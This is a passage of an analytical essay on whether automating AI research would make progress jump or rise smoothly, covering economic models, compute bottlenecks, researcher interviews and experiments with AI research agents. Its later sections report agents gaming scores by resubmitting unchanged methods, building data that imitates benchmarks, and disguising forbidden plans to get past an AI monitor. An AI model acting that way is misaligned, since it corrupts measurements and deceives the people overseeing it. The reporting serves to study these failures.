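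How sudden the rise looks also depends on how the human share falls over time. A laboratory that started at *s* = 0 and automated another ten percentage points of its work every year would reach ten times the human level of output after nine years and 900 times in the tenth. A laboratory that halved its human share every year would double its output every year for nearly a decade and then stop growing. Only the first would seem to its staff to have crossed a threshold, though both moved along the same curve.

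The more AI labor a laboratory has, the further the human part of a project must shrink before people stop limiting output. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, suggest that a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times. At *s* = 0, such a laboratory would have to cut the human part of the 40-hour project to about a second and a half to reach that point. As their title implies, output can rise very steeply without a jump. Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and add that a shortage of human labor would weaken it.

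### What the removal test measures

On Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the figure arbitrary and places it somewhat past parity, the point at which losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people. The choice of milestone matters because a different definition can double or triple the forecast for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

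Cotra thinks that if all human researchers stopped work today, teams of agents would probably get "catastrophically stuck" within weeks. She isn't sure, because agents can already run for a long time, start other agents and leave them notes, and tens of thousands of them might eventually make some progress with a great deal of bad code. Nobody would easily notice when AI first became able to do research without humans, because no company would hand over its research to AI that was barely able to do it.

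In the task model, if even one task is beyond the AI and *s* is below 1, removing everyone reduces output to zero. The removal test therefore gives a 100% loss whether people do half the work or 0.2% of it, even though output at *s* = 0 has reached 500 times the human level by the time they do 0.2%. The measured loss then drops abruptly when the AI takes over the last task, although output does not change abruptly there.

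This assumes that the AI can't do the last tasks at all, but it might be able to do them badly. Suppose AI matches people on 99% of the work, but on the last 1% it needs many hours to do what a person does in one. There is again 900 times as much AI labor as human labor, and *s* = 0.

| AI hours to match one human hour on the last 1% | Output with people | Output without people | Loss from removing people |
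|---|---|---|---|
| AI can't do it | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 108 | 9 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 173 | 82 | 53% |
| 100 | 503 | 452 | 10% |
| 1 | 901 | 900 | 0.1% |

Here the loss declines smoothly as 1/(1 + 900*q*), where *q* is the number of human hours of work that the AI does in an hour on the last 1%. The loss reaches Cotra's 25% line when the AI takes 300 hours to do one human hour of that work, so this laboratory would count as fully automated while its AI was still terrible at part of the job. Parity comes much earlier. Both losses are measured from the same joint output, so parity is the point where AI alone produces as much as people alone. The second row is already past it.

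Cotra's own guess is slower. She expects AI to become barely able to do AI research alone within a couple of years, to reach parity a couple of years later, and to do better without people within another year. She thinks parity would mean millions of effective researchers instead of thousands.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that enough AI hours can substitute for skill. This is plausible for debugging, where an agent can keep trying until the program runs. It is much less plausible for choosing a research question, because many poor choices can't be combined into a good one, and somebody still has to recognize a good one if it turns up. For tasks like that, the laboratory may stay in the first row until AI has the skill, and then move down several rows at once.

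### When AI alone beats the team

People can also make AI's results worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has some information about a question, receives an AI recommendation and then decides. The advice could never make a perfectly rational person do worse, since they could ignore it, but real people often count the same evidence twice. For example, a doctor who has seen a test result may treat it as further support for an AI diagnosis that already took the test into account.

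The outcome depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. When the overlap is small, the team does better than either the person or the AI alone, until the AI improves enough to do best by itself. When the overlap is moderate, weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, stronger AI makes the team the best option, and still stronger AI does best without the person. When the overlap is large, the best option switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. In all three cases, AI alone eventually does best if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

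Decision quality need not jump with the direct switch to AI alone. If an organization switches as soon as AI alone is as accurate as the person, accuracy doesn't change that day, but the number of decisions it can make could increase enormously because each one no longer uses human time. Whether to believe an experiment is a decision of this kind, so a laboratory might gain far more from handing that decision to AI than a comparison of accuracy would suggest. However, the model covers only single decisions with a right answer, and a research project involves considerably more than that.

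*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) presents another theoretical model, which compares the cost of assigning a task to an employee and to an AI agent, including the cost of things going wrong. Under its assumptions, organizations can replace staff abruptly, or keep a lasting mixture of people and AI when some tasks carry more risk than others. The main assumption, presented as a premise rather than a finding, is that the cost of more capable AI rises no faster than the cost of more skilled people. Even if it holds, employment could fall abruptly while output changes smoothly, because the firm switches when the two options cost about the same.

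In chess, AI eventually overtook human-AI teams. In "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, which allowed players to use computers, teams of humans and programs beat both the best humans and the best programs, even though the programs were already superhuman. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human usually contributed less by finding moves than by deciding which program to trust when programs disagreed. Then the programs became so strong that this no longer helped. Choosing between programs became useful again when engines that worked on quite different principles appeared, but by then a program made the choice.

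Cotra uses chess to illustrate the end point, at which the human contributes nothing. A person with an AI teammate can still draw against an AI opponent by deferring to the teammate on every move.

As far as the record shows, chess-playing strength did not jump when people stopped contributing. Their contribution shrank until it was no longer worth the trouble. The precedent is also a reason not to assume that people will always choose between options, which in research would mean picking the next experiment. But the result of a chess game is known within a few hours at most, and everybody agrees on what winning means. An AI system that picks research questions may wait months for evidence of whether it picked well, which gives it much less to learn from and gives people longer to remain useful.

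### Why the human share could fall gradually

Human time per project can shrink without any particular step disappearing. Suppose an agent stops for a researcher's 15-minute check each time it completes work that would take a person an hour. A 40-hour project then takes ten hours of her time, and she finishes four times as many projects as she would by hand. If the agent can do eight hours' worth of work between checks, the project takes her 75 minutes and she finishes 32 times as many. At 40 hours' worth, one check covers the whole project and she finishes 160 times as many. At 400 hours' worth, one check covers ten projects, which is 90 seconds per project.

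Output keeps growing in proportion to the length of the tasks people can delegate until AI labor runs out, with no jump at 40 hours, where the agent first completes an entire project alone. This fits a laboratory that repeatedly halves the human share of its work.

The arithmetic fails if checking takes longer when there's more to check. If review takes a quarter of the time the work would have taken by hand, the human share stays at 25% whether the agent stops every hour or once a month. Software reviewers have partly avoided this by reviewing less. Benjamin Jones observes that laboratories add verification tasks when mistakes are costly, and he suggests that AI able to verify its own work may be critical for reducing the human share.

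New tools may also create new tasks for people. In her discussion of his paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall considers particle physics, where computers transformed key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. A physicist who no longer calculates by hand may spend the time designing an analysis that was previously impossible. In AI research, staff who no longer write code might supervise agents, and the human share of the old work would then fall much faster than people's working hours.

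Cost could also keep people involved. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run. Training an AI system to be fairly accurate is relatively cheap, but each further improvement costs more than the last, so paying people to handle what the AI gets wrong eventually becomes cheaper than improving it.

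In a hypothetical example, people would charge $100,000 for some body of work, correcting the AI's errors costs that amount times its error rate *e*, and the AI system costs $10/*e* regardless of how much work it does. At an error rate of 1%, the AI and the corrections cost $1,000 each. Cutting errors to 0.1% would save $900 on corrections but add $9,000 to the cost of the AI, so the firm stops at 1%. With a hundred times as much work, the error rate with the lowest total cost would be 0.1%. A larger market for the same AI therefore reduces the human share of the work, though in this example it never reaches zero.

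Li and colleagues estimate these trade-offs for work that computer vision could help with, using 420 tasks in 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 workers and experts. They find that individual firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for such tasks, mostly through partial automation. That share rises sharply if one AI service supplies the whole economy.

This may not fully apply to an AI company, which can use one system for thousands of copies of the same work and so looks more like the economy-wide case. The calculation also counts only the wages that automation saves. A laboratory with a human in the loop also loses time waiting, while AI labor that could be doing research sits idle. These losses grow as AI copies become more numerous or faster, which strengthens the case for paying for the last bit of accuracy.

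*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also predicts a gradual change, but through a different mechanism. In its model, the economy produces data that make machines better at more tasks. As long as the tasks are complements, meaning that *s* is no higher than 1, machines improve at the next task fast enough to keep automation spreading, but the automated share never reaches 100% in finite time. Automation can therefore be complete in the long run without there being a date on which the last human step goes. The model describes a whole economy, though, and a single laboratory could run out of human steps much sooner.

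### When a handover does cause a jump

Jones and Tonetti add a reason to doubt that handing over a task raises productivity by itself. If machines improve smoothly, a firm switches a task from people to machines at exactly the point where the two cost the same. The handover therefore gains nothing that day, and the benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Over time it can be very large. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. (They measured which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT's research tool, which they themselves call a "heroic" measurement.)

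The argument assumes a smooth transition, which may not happen in AI research. Laboratories often don't hand over a task because the AI isn't reliable enough at any price. Suppose an agent costs $5 for work that takes a researcher an hour and costs $100, but its conclusions are too often wrong to use. When a new model fixes that, the laboratory switches at a twentieth of the researcher's cost rather than at equal cost, and the work stops waiting for a person at the same time.

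If one new model did this for all of the last 1% of the work, output in the *s* = 0 example would rise from 100 times the human level to 900 times as soon as the laboratory trusted the model. If successive models each became reliable at another tenth of that work, output would rise to about 111 times the human level after the first model, 200 after the fifth, 500 after the eighth and its ceiling of about 900 after the ninth, so the tenth would add nothing.

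## How much would copies and speed add with no human steps?

In the finite-labor model, a fully automated laboratory produces 900 times the output of its human staff, because 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, count as 900 times the labor. The model treats copies and speed as interchangeable and assumes that the AI never waits for anything except people. In a real laboratory, copies would often repeat one another's work, and a training run takes hours or weeks no matter how quickly someone thought of it. Both problems reduce the gain below 900-fold, but estimates of how much differ.

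### Why speed is worth more than copies

Economists allow for repeated work with a parallelization exponent, which is the power to which they raise the number of researchers to get their effective number. If *N* is the number of researchers, *v* is how fast each one works compared with a person, and *λ* is the exponent, then

$$\text{effective labor} = v \times N^{\lambda}$$

At *λ* = 1, researchers never duplicate each other's work. At *λ* = 0.4, doubling the number of researchers increases effective labor by only 32%, and 30 researchers do the work of about 3.9 who never overlap. If each of the 30 also works 30 times as fast as a person, effective labor is 30 × 3.9, or about 117 times that of one person. Running 900 copies at human speed would supply the same raw labor but only about 15 times the effective labor of one person.

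| Exponent | 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 900 copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 0.7 | 324 | 117 |
| 0.4 | 117 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 8 |

A team that runs 30 times as fast gets the full 30-fold gain, because it does in one month what it would otherwise do in two and a half years, making the same mistakes, learning from them and changing its plans in the same order. A team 30 times as large still has only one month in which to learn. The full gain from speed applies only to the work the AI does itself, not to training runs.

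No one has measured the exponent for AI researchers. In their 2025 essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use numbers that imply an exponent of about 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers and about 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. The 0.4 comes from the discussion under the essay, where the person who proposed it called it "around the harshest penalty I've heard of" and believed it came from studies of software engineering. Those studies would have been about human programmers, who have to explain things to one another in meetings. AI copies that share notes and code might do better, or they might do worse because they tend to have the same ideas.

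### Can a laboratory have too many researchers?

With a fixed exponent, extra researchers always help a little. With an exponent of 0.4, a million copies at human speed are worth about 250 researchers who never overlap, and a billion are worth about 4,000. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers it implausible that this continues without limit. Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, starts from the premise that finding ideas differs from making goods. Doubling everything that goes into a factory can at least produce the same goods twice, but a second research team may only repeat the first team's work, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing.

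Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to produce robots more cheaply. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the factory could make use of more engineers. He calls such tools and methods parallelization technology. In his model, the effective amount of research is the smaller of the labor available and the labor that this technology can put to use.

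Suppose a laboratory's tools can keep at most 10,000 researchers usefully busy. With 4,000 researchers, it gains from each one it adds. But if it has 200,000 AI copies, 190,000 of them add nothing until the tools improve, and improving them is a research problem with its own limit. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than such limits. If so, there could be steady gains from extra researchers in past data, but little evidence of where those gains would stop.

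He sees two obstacles in AI research. The first is what he calls serial depth, meaning that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips. The second is coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they come up with different plans, learn from each other's results, spread out over the promising directions and fit their findings together. They can't avoid this by trying everything at once, since a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions, far too many to store, let alone test.

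Automation should ease the coordination problem. Trammell expects that the move from human to machine researchers could bring "a large one-time jump" in how many can work together productively, because AI instances can start with identical weights and context and work from shared records. This is something like a threshold, but the jump could come before the last human step is automated, since agents can already share logs while people supervise them. The jump would be less useful if every copy had the same blind spots. Trammell suspects that Einstein and Bohr together advanced quantum physics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have, although he expects that developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones.

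After the jump, the number of AI researchers keeps growing as better algorithms let a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. How much this helps depends on how quickly the ceiling rises.

| Parallelization technology improves | Result after full automation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The usual models hold, including their predictions of explosive progress |
| Faster than the technological frontier advances, but more slowly than research inputs grow | Progress still explodes, but later |
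| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI research, and Trammell suggests finding out by giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents. His argument doesn't establish that the ceiling is low. If the one-time jump raised it a thousandfold, a laboratory might not reach it for years. He also points out that AI can speed up research without more instances, for example if each one gets better at choosing experiments.

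### Why five researchers named experiment compute

Experiment compute is the computing power that a laboratory spends on running experiments rather than on running its AI researchers. In the project about duplicate pages, an AI with 30-fold speed needs 80 minutes for its own work and a day for the training runs. If each result determines the next question, one AI working around the clock finishes about 345 such projects a year. A researcher working by hand finishes about 50, so the AI completes about seven times as many projects despite working 30 times as fast. An AI that did its own work instantly would finish 365, because the training runs would still take a day per project.

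Copies can run several such chains of experiments at once if there are enough chips. Once all the chips are in use, the laboratory can only try to choose its experiments better or make them smaller.

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five researchers and asked them to imagine a company in this position (the results came out a year later). In the scenario, the AI copies had their own chips, so they took no computing power away from experiments, and the company's computing power kept growing at its recent pace. The interviewers first asked each researcher about a real project that had taken at least a month, and then how long it would take to make several years' worth of ordinary progress.

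| Researcher | One past project | Ordinary progress and the time it would take | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times faster | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times faster, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 times faster | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 at first, about 3 over a decade |
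| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 at first, 5 to 10 over a decade |

Forethought summarizes the estimates as progress 2 to 20 times faster, with great uncertainty. Only one of the five researchers estimated a speedup above ten times. Even after a harsh penalty for duplicated work, the copies in this scenario supply 117 times the labor, so all five expected most of the extra labor to be wasted or left waiting.

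Most of them blamed the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments are already waiting for chips, so having more people to think of new ones would not help much. Another could list many things worth improving, such as the model's architecture, its training data and the way it learns, but testing each change would take computing power.

The researchers disagreed much more about whether AI could get more out of the same chips. The interviewers asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if no experiment had a bug, and the answers ran from 5% to five times. If experiments always ran at the smallest useful scale, the estimates ran from 5% to ten times. One researcher estimated that better allocation of people and chips would speed up the whole project by 5%, and another said 10 to 100 times. So they could all name experiment compute as the bottleneck and still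 mean very different things. If better choices could make the same chips ten times as productive, research could still speed up a lot despite this bottleneck.

Small experiments are the most obvious way around a shortage of chips. They usually take few chips to run and are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code, which AI labor would cut to almost nothing. But results don't always carry over to larger models. One interviewee pointed out that training on human feedback, which helped make GPT-3 and GPT-4 useful, may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 at all, so a laboratory could have run millions of small tests on GPT-2 without discovering the method's value. Some work needs few chips at any scale, such as finding better prompts, building the software around a model, or fine-tuning it for special purposes, and the researchers expected abundant labor to help more there.

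The interviews are weak evidence about the exact numbers. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and thinks they best represent those who expect fairly rapid progress. The five were also guessing about AI colleagues a year or two before agents could run long series of experiments. Their doubts about computing power have held up better, since a capable agent still has to wait for a training run.

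One of them expected the company to use its surplus labor to get more computing power, for example by hiring out its AI agents. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a wider version of this, in which software research speeds up work in other fields and the extra income pays for more research. In their model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as tasks are automated quickly enough. Over a few months, however, a laboratory mostly has to work with the chips it has.

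### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that people who doubt that very fast AI researchers would help much should ask how much very slow human researchers would hurt. Their essay compares three imaginary companies, each with 10 million years of chip time, measured in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centers.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
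| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company that has hired quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp stands for an AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after full automation, with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp is NormalCorp with fewer, less talented staff who think 50 times more slowly. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of a year to match what SlowCorp achieves in a year. Since AutomatedCorp has at least as large an advantage over NormalCorp, it should also be at least ten times faster, and their best guess for that speedup is about 20.

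Much of the argument's force comes from imagining aliens who have the same chips as we do but think 50 times more slowly. They could run the same thought experiment and conclude that staff as fast as humans would hardly help, because chips would limit progress. If our own companies really do get much more done than SlowCorp would, the aliens would be wrong. Anyone who claims that extra speed stops being useful just above the human level therefore needs some evidence that the human level is special.

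Greenblatt and Lifland raise one possible reason that AI companies might gain much less from more research labor than they would lose from less. A farmer who has balanced his land and water will lose most of his wheat if the water drops to a hundredth, but will gain little from a hundred times as much. AI companies might have struck a similar balance, since they choose how much to spend on staff and on chips. They answer that the computing power used for research has grown more than ten-million-fold in the twelve years since AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and research has kept benefiting. A company also can't have balanced its staff's thinking speed against anything, because it can't buy staff who think 50 times as fast.

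One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised an objection that is harder to answer. The commenter held that what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models, and that this number has hardly grown because the models grew along with the chips. If so, the ten-million-fold increase isn't evidence about having too much labor for too few experiments. Someone replied that a company short of large experiments could aim for smaller models. It might use about a thousandth of the computing power for its final training run, a loss they put at a little over four years of algorithmic progress, and run many more experiments near that size. The first commenter found this plausible, but doubted that anyone could have discovered tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on something the size of GPT-2.

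Another commenter worked out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and wouldn't know how to use them. Its usual training runs take longer than a week, so it couldn't finish one. It would struggle mostly because its methods were designed for a different mix of people and chips. A company that had always had slow staff would have automated the routine parts and built training runs that finish in a day. The comparison should use that company, but nobody knows how much it would get done. This seems the most damaging objection to the tenfold figure, since some of SlowCorp's troubles have nothing to do with slow thinking. However, the objection doesn't apply to the aliens, and it gives no reason to think the gain from automation would be small.

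Other commenters questioned how much the 50 years of thinking would help. One suspected that thinking longer about an experiment's design soon stops improving it, because researchers learn which experiments are worth running mainly by running them. Another thought that 1,000 groups of AI researchers might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and considered a tenfold gain more likely than a 20-fold one. With an exponent of 0.4, AutomatedCorp has about 240 times the effective labor of NormalCorp, before counting its better staff, so even the essay's best guess assumes that limited chips keep most of that extra labor from speeding up progress.

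### Can labor take the place of chips?

Whether a laboratory could use 117 times the labor depends on how easily labor can replace experiment compute. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, from the finite-labor model can also describe this, applied to labor and compute instead of tasks. A laboratory can make up for a shortage of chips with more careful thought if *s* is above 1, but the shortage limits progress if *s* is below 1.

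Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *s* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying a great deal more compute per employee, the two must be fairly easy to exchange. In their model,

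$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = s\,\ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. With 27 observations, each for one company in one year, they estimated *s* at 2.58. When wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used 2.58% more compute per employee.

The largest models had grown enormously over the decade, so an experiment close to their size needed far more compute in 2024 than in 2014. In the second version, they changed only the input, using the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of *s* fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *s* is zero, extra labor adds nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

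The two versions disagree because they price the same purchases differently. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell while companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when one thing can substitute for another. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages while companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as buyers do when they can't do without something.

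To see what is at stake, suppose a laboratory spends its money as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. In a later comment, Whitfill cites press figures of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute had about 59% of the total. If that was a sensible balance, then 117 times as much effective labor with the same chips raises research output by a factor of

$$\left(0.59 + 0.41 \times 117^{\frac{s-1}{s}}\right)^{\frac{s}{s-1}}$$

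| Elasticity between labor and compute | Output with 117 times the labor and the same chips |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 (near-frontier experiments) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2.58 (raw compute) | 31 |

This arithmetic is illustrative, but its results cover the whole range of the debate. Replacing each member of a company's staff with 30 fast copies would leave research no faster in one version of the same study and make it about 31 times faster in the other. Forethought's interviewees gave a range of 2 to 20, which corresponds to an *s* between about 0.6 and 1.6, on either side of the dividing line of 1.

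The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research compute to training compute for only one company in one year, OpenAI in 2024, where a press report put it at one to three. They applied that ratio to every company and year. This weakens the second version most, because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data. Once the calculation also holds training compute fixed, only the number of employees can vary with wages, and the headcounts include office and sales staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Its closeness to zero may reflect how AI companies hired more than how they traded off people against experiments.

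The raw-compute version has better data, but its estimate varies with the sample and method. It is 2.30 for DeepMind alone, whose wage records are the most reliable, and 1.49 for the years since 2020. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, it dropped to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test, but this estimate is below 1 and the other two are above it. They also note that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of the companies' training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but doing so changed it completely.

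In the comments, Whitfill conceded another problem with the raw-compute version. Better algorithms let a company run the same experiment with less computing power, so compute had become even cheaper than the estimate assumed. Correcting for this should lower the estimate, because it means companies needed a larger fall in price to shift as much as they did. The correction doesn't affect the version with near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms make the large models cheaper to train in the same proportion.

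Both versions also treat all employees as alike. They measure what happens when a company hires more people, and no company has ever hired people who think 30 times as fast or choose experiments far better than anyone alive. If thinking speed or judgment substitutes for chips better than headcount does, the true figure for AI labor would be higher than either estimate. Whitfill also allows that *s* may change over time, so progress might accelerate for a while and then die out as *s* falls below 1.

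The copies also need chips, which Forethought's scenario supplied without taking any from experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland instead assume that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its computing power to run its researchers. The formula gives a similar share for a laboratory that must divide a fixed stock of chips between experiments and AI copies. At *s* = 1 and with an exponent of 0.4, the laboratory's output is highest when about 22% of the chips run copies. Giving the copies half of the chips would cut output by about 12%, because the added copies would mostly duplicate each other's work while taking chips from the experiments.

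Companies have begun to make this trade. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The statement doesn't show whether the share has since come close to a fifth.

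## Where do AI systems already do research without human steps?

No laboratory has handed all its research to AI, so the gains from copies and speed have only been calculated, but AI agents already do some single research tasks on their own. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave an agent a program that trains a small language model and let it edit the code for about two days. Each trial took about five minutes on one chip. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by about 11%.

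If Karpathy had spent 15 minutes judging each of the 700 results, he would have needed 175 hours, more than four working weeks, to review two days of the agent's work. He didn't need to judge them because the training program measured how well each version had learned. The agent took the task from assignment to a checked result, so on this task it was research labor.

### Why a score can replace the person who checks

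When a researcher delegates a task to AI, a person usually has to check the result of every attempt. If a program scores the results instead, a person only has to decide once, at the start, what counts as better and turn it into a measurement. After that, each attempt uses only computing power.

Suppose a researcher needs 100 hours to build a reliable automatic score and one hour to judge a result herself. With 50 results, she should judge them herself, since that takes only 50 hours. With 10,000 results, building the score takes 36 seconds of her time per result. As the agents try more ideas, the human share of the work shrinks and the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law rises, even though she still has to build the score.

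This works only if the score takes little time and money to compute, because agents may need it hundreds of times. A higher score must also still mean a better result when an agent is searching for any way to raise it. The speed of a program usually meets both conditions. One example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and test changes to code. Cunningham and Shetty cite Google's own claims that AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of the code for training its Gemini models by 23% and recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power through better scheduling. They expect agents to find it harder to improve the main training run of a large model, since testing a change at full scale takes a long time and a lot of money.

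### From 3 times faster to 52 times faster

Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same code, which trains a small AI system, as much as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

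The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Comparing models with each other on the same code, or with the researcher, is more informative, but neither comparison shows how long a person would need to reach 52 times. A fourfold speedup is two doublings and a 52-fold speedup is 5.7, so at a steady two to four hours per doubling, a person would take 11 to 23 hours. The true figure is probably higher, because people find the easiest savings first.

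Another Anthropic project, also from April 2026, looks more like research. Agents had to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and the scoring rules. The method they found didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so using it there would still have taken human work.

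### The automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment of the same kind. It covered ten faults for which other researchers had already built benchmarks, such as flattering the user, making false statements that contradict the model's internal knowledge, and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents had to find training methods that reduce one fault at a time in a small, publicly available model.

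Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a literature survey that other agents had prepared, chose a method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. A separate AI monitor read the code and could reject it. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, a separate program scored it, and the result went to a forum where the other agents could build on it.

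The score combined three to five benchmarks through a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third scored zero, not the 40% an ordinary average would give. Methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions didn't count. The agents never saw one further benchmark, which tested whether the improvement was real. For all ten faults, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimized only a single benchmark, the gains didn't generalize, so the quality of the unsupervised work depended on how people had designed the score.

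The closest example of AI improving its own successor is Claude Sonnet 5's work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 reduced all ten faults in the early version and brought its alignment score to 65%, while the released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full training. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten faults.

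### Why the human comparison is not direct

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers handed in an idea and never learned how it scored, while the agents saw every score and revised. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, which might not have happened if the researchers had been allowed a second attempt. The agents' result for each fault was also the best of about 150 methods, while people had submitted only about four. If the agents' and people's ideas were equally good, the best of 150 would beat the best of four about 97% of the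 time, and would win on all seven faults more than 80% of the time.

The contest is therefore little evidence of whose ideas are better, but it does show that agents can produce many ideas cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, so five agents running for 6.4 hours cost $128, while one human idea cost up to $1,200. Neither figure includes the chips for training. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison either. They use it to argue for dividing the work so that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search, and people refine what the agents find.

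A second test gives better evidence of whether the agents needed direction. In 30 runs, the agents began by faithfully trying a human's idea, which they could then change or drop. In another 30, they chose their own starting point and did about equally well. Both groups had read the same literature, presumably nearly all written by people, so the test measures only how much one researcher's steering adds beyond that reading.

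This was possible because a training run took only 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, and agents can't try 150 methods if each takes several days to score. They worry that alignment research could therefore speed up less than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

### When agents raise the score without doing the work

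The monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score through random variation. In ten it built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a re-run that scored well by chance, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

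Even a small rate of cheating can make a measurement useless. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. Someone had to decide which estimate to believe, and in research that would be a human step that the automatic score was supposed to remove.

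### What six AI models added to two years of human work

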